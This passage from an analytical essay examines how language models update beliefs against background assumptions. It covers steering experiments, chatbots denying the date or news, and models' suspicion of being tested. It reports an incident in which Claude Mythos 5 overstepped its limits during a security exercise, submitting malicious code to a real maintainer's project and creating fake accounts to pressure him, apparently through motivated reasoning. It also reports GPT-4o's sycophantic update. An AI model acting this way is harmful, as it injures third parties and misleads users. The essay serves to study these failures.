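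The two are connected, though, because the prior for one question can help determine γ for another. In the earlier example of a setting that may be staged, a single report multiplies the odds on the claim by 1.6 if the reasoner gives staging a probability of 0.5, and by 3.9 if it gives staging a probability of 0.01. Steering that lowered the log odds of staging by 4.6, taking its probability from 0.5 to 0.01, would only shift the prior for staging, but it would also change how much a report counts toward the claim. Researchers could check for this by steering a model away from suspecting that it is being tested, giving it different numbers of news reports, and measuring whether each report moves its belief in the event further than it did without steering.

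In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, then asked about the capital. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions to rely on the context or ignore it, and found a single direction in one layer that tracked which instruction it had received. When they removed the instruction and set the activity along that direction by hand, the model answered "London" at one setting and "Paris" at the other. It gave the intended answer at both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the instructions. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the version without the extra training, which means the training hadn't created it. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly describes a single direction that shifts four small models between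 what they learned in training and what the context states.

This kind of control comes closer to γ, since it affects how a model uses whatever the context contains. But it works like a switch between following the context and ignoring it, whereas a reasoner who weighs evidence would trust a good source more than a poor one and a plausible claim more than an absurd one. Minder and colleagues also found that the control worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when it had to reason from the context.

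*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studies a more specific background assumption, trust in a news brand. When a model that processes both images and text judged whether to believe a story, a credible brand could override the story's content. Steering against credibility reduced this effect by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the content. However, the experiment steered the model only on stories from high-credibility brands. A constant push towards "not credible" would also narrow the gap between those stories and others, so this result may again reflect a shift in *b*.

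How much a model relies on past evidence seems harder to change by steering. In the coin experiments, Llama 3.1 8B treated a record of 64 tosses as worth about 17 new ones, and a record of 8 as worth about 5. *Same Answer, Different Future* reports that adding the average difference in activations between long and short records to the activations for a short record left it worth only 3 to 5 new tosses. The researchers suggest that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead estimate its strength from the text each time. If so, steering at one point in the computation has no stored count to change. By contrast, removing a thousand weights in the sycophancy experiments did change how strongly models responded to both users and reliable sources.

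### Whether the result extends to fine-tuning

Steering and fine-tuning are mathematically related. Many layers of a neural network multiply their input by a grid of weights and then add a fixed list of numbers, called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing the bias. A developer could therefore make a steering vector permanent by adding it to the bias. Fine-tuning can do more than a steering vector because it can also change the grid, and with it how the layer responds to different inputs.

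Some fine-tuning resembles steering in practice. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. It compared the addition's contributions at 20 tokens of a training example with those at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. For most of the tasks, nearly all of these contributions lay along a single line. But their size and sign could depend on the text, whereas in the formula the push is the same everywhere. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its later training. They concluded that this training had made unwanted behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to bring back with examples.

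These findings make it plausible that some fine-tuning mainly shifts *b*, but this is an inference, because Bigelow and colleagues did not fine-tune any models. Other training seems to have changed γ. In the alias experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, for example, training affected how much a model learned from later definitions. Synthetic document fine-tuning may change both *b* and γ, though it may not have changed the models' trust in search results.

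Researchers could find out by applying the formula to the same model before and after fine-tuning. They would give each version different numbers of reports (*N*) against the claim and plot the log odds of the claim being false against *N*^(1−α), using a value of α that fits both versions. If training had only shifted the prior, the line would move down without changing its slope. If training had also changed how the model weighs the reports, the slope would change too.

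## What deployed systems do when evidence conflicts with their assumptions

Outside controlled experiments, people usually notice a model's background assumptions when it denies something obvious. They publish the conversations that surprised or amused them, so these cases can show that a failure happens but are weak evidence of how often it happens. Most of these cases also lack controls, so several explanations remain possible.

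### Models that doubt the date or the news

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI founding member, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that when Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, it replied that he was trying to trick it. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* links its later change to Karpathy switching on its Google Search tool. With live information, Gemini expressed astonishment and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

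A screenshot of a search page contains much the same information as a search tool's results. The simplest explanation for Gemini's different responses is that it trusted its own tool but distrusted screenshots from a user it already suspected of trickery. If so, the search changed Gemini's belief about the date because Gemini also assumed that the tool returns real pages, an assumption that nothing in the conversation challenged.

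This explanation is an inference from one conversation. The articles and screenshots may already have weakened Gemini's confidence, so that almost any further evidence would have produced the change. Switching on a tool can also change the instructions the software puts in the context, and those instructions may include the date. A search tool that returned pages dated 2031 would be a useful control. If Gemini accepted that date as readily, the tool's authority would explain the change better than the quality of the evidence.

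It would also help to know whether Gemini, after the search, accepted a screenshot of some other event from 2025. If it did, its new belief about the date had changed what it counted as evidence. If it still called such pictures fake, it had corrected the year but still distrusted the user. Either way, a new conversation without the search tool or a stated date could begin with the same mistake.

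The chatbots that Wired questioned about the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 had less evidence to respond to. Wired put the same question to the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shortly before 9 a.m. New York time. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude also denied the capture at first, answering that it "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". Claude then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. ChatGPT denied the capture and didn't correct itself.

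Claude's first answer was no better informed than ChatGPT's, but it mentioned the date when its information stopped, and a search followed. A model that treats its training data as complete up to the present has no reason to search, so it never finds the evidence that would correct it. ChatGPT's answer is consistent with this. It had only the user's question to suggest that anything had happened, so the case shows a failure to look for evidence more clearly than a refusal to accept it.

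The cause may also lie outside the model, because a company's software or hidden instructions can determine when a free chatbot searches. A product designed to limit searches could have given the same answer. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that chatbots able to search may not be optimised for questions about breaking news. Even Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, disputed the capture, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

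### The suspicion of being tested

A trusted source can't settle whether a conversation is a test as easily as it can settle what year it is, because whoever built the test could have supplied the source too. Even a moderate suspicion that this happened can greatly weaken further reports, preventing them from establishing most of what they otherwise would, as the calculation about staged settings showed.

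The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. AISI was in fact testing the model, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the suspicion resists evidence, since a model that was very good at recognising tests would produce the same result.

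To tell whether a model is good at recognizing tests or just suspicious in general, researchers also need to know how often the same model suspects a test in real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites one such figure published by OpenAI. In the company's internal traffic, the rate of reasoning about being in a simulation was 0.76%. That figure comes from a different developer and concerns a slightly different suspicion, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

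Suppose, though, that a single model had both rates. It would be about 126 times as likely to become suspicious in a test as in real use, so its suspicion would be strong evidence of a test. But if only one conversation in 1,000 were a test, about 89% of the conversations in which it became suspicious would still be real.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity for each transcript in an automated audit, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the suspicion to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%, and Opus 5 in 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report which way the choices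 changed or by how much.

In its document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic allows Claude to suspect that it is being tested, but asks it to behave the same way whether or not it does, and to act as if the consequences may be real. Training on this principle would try to reduce the assumption's effect on behavior while leaving the assumption in place. That may be easier than convincing a model that a setting is real.

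Sometimes the people running a test give the model a false assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Since Claude had good reason to start with the wrong assumption, the relevant question is how it responded to signs that the systems were real.

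Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This wider review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Claude presumably had no opportunity for such a break-in in most of the 481 million transcripts, so dividing four by that total wouldn't give a useful failure rate.

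### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it was unsure to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

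Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident to find out. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nobody was at risk.

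The clarifications didn't lower the rate of attack. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although preparing an attack also counted as continuing it. They did change its answers to direct questions. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

If the attacks had depended on the belief that the maintainer was simulated, evidence that changed this belief should have reduced them. The researchers argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task, rather than making an honest mistake about what was real. In support, they list 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they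 compared.

Mythos 5's most common argument, which appeared in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, but many human programmers use such files. In Bayesian terms, it treated evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 as if the ratio were large.

Some of the other arguments resemble Gemini's doubts about the date. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. In about 1%, it took agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation. It would presumably have taken disagreement as a flaw in the simulation, so its suspicion would have risen either way, which violates the martingale property.

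The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. They had Claude Opus 5 judge whether the results of Mythos 5's actions supported a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. Opus 5 found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for it in one. Mythos 5's answers therefore moved against the evidence, at least as Opus 5 judged it, which is hard to explain as ordinary updating from a strong prior.

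Mythos 5 might still have assumed during the attack that everything was simulated, then reconsidered when someone asked. A direct question draws attention to whether the maintainer is real, and the instance that answers it has a different context from the one that continues the task. In many of the models' attacks in the replay, the chain of thought never mentioned harm to real people, so some attacks may have involved no judgement about whether the situation was real.

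Mythos 5 may also have continued because the edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps, in what looked like the model's own notes. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model favours an earlier answer it can see, and Mythos 5 may similarly have favoured a plan it could see. Sixteen pieces of information had not stopped the model, but when the researchers added a section that ruled the maintainer out of bounds and told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Repeating the replay with the clarifications in place and the attack removed from the plan would show how much the plan contributed.

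Mythos 5 might also have detected that the replay was artificial, in which case its assumption would have been correct. This probably isn't the main explanation, because its chain of thought raised the possibility that the results of its actions were artificial in only 9% of runs. However, a model can treat a replay as possibly artificial without writing that down.

A model can also behave better when it suspects a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replay, and the researchers think this was partly because it more often considered that it was in an alignment evaluation. A model that thinks its target is fake may see no harm in attacking, so evidence that the situation is real could make it safer. But a model that thinks testers are judging its conduct has a reason to refrain, and the same evidence could make it less safe.

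### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

The clearest public case of training changing how readily a deployed model agrees with users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It first edited the system prompt to limit the problem, then restored the old weights, which reversed the change. The model's behaviour had changed across conversations because of new training, not because users had argued it out of its earlier standards.

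OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that together these changes had weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the mathematical account of how ratings can amplify agreement, but because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the users' ratings contributed. OpenAI had also missed the problem in testing before release. Results from small trials with users had looked good, and none of the tests that decided the release specifically measured sycophancy.

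Many of the complaints about the GPT-4o update were about flattery and emotional validation, which may have different causes from deference on factual questions. To find out whether the update also changed how GPT-4o weighed evidence, researchers would have needed to give both versions the same false claims and well-supported corrections. The same comparison matters when a developer trains a model to hold firm under pushback, because that training can also make the model less willing to accept a good correction.
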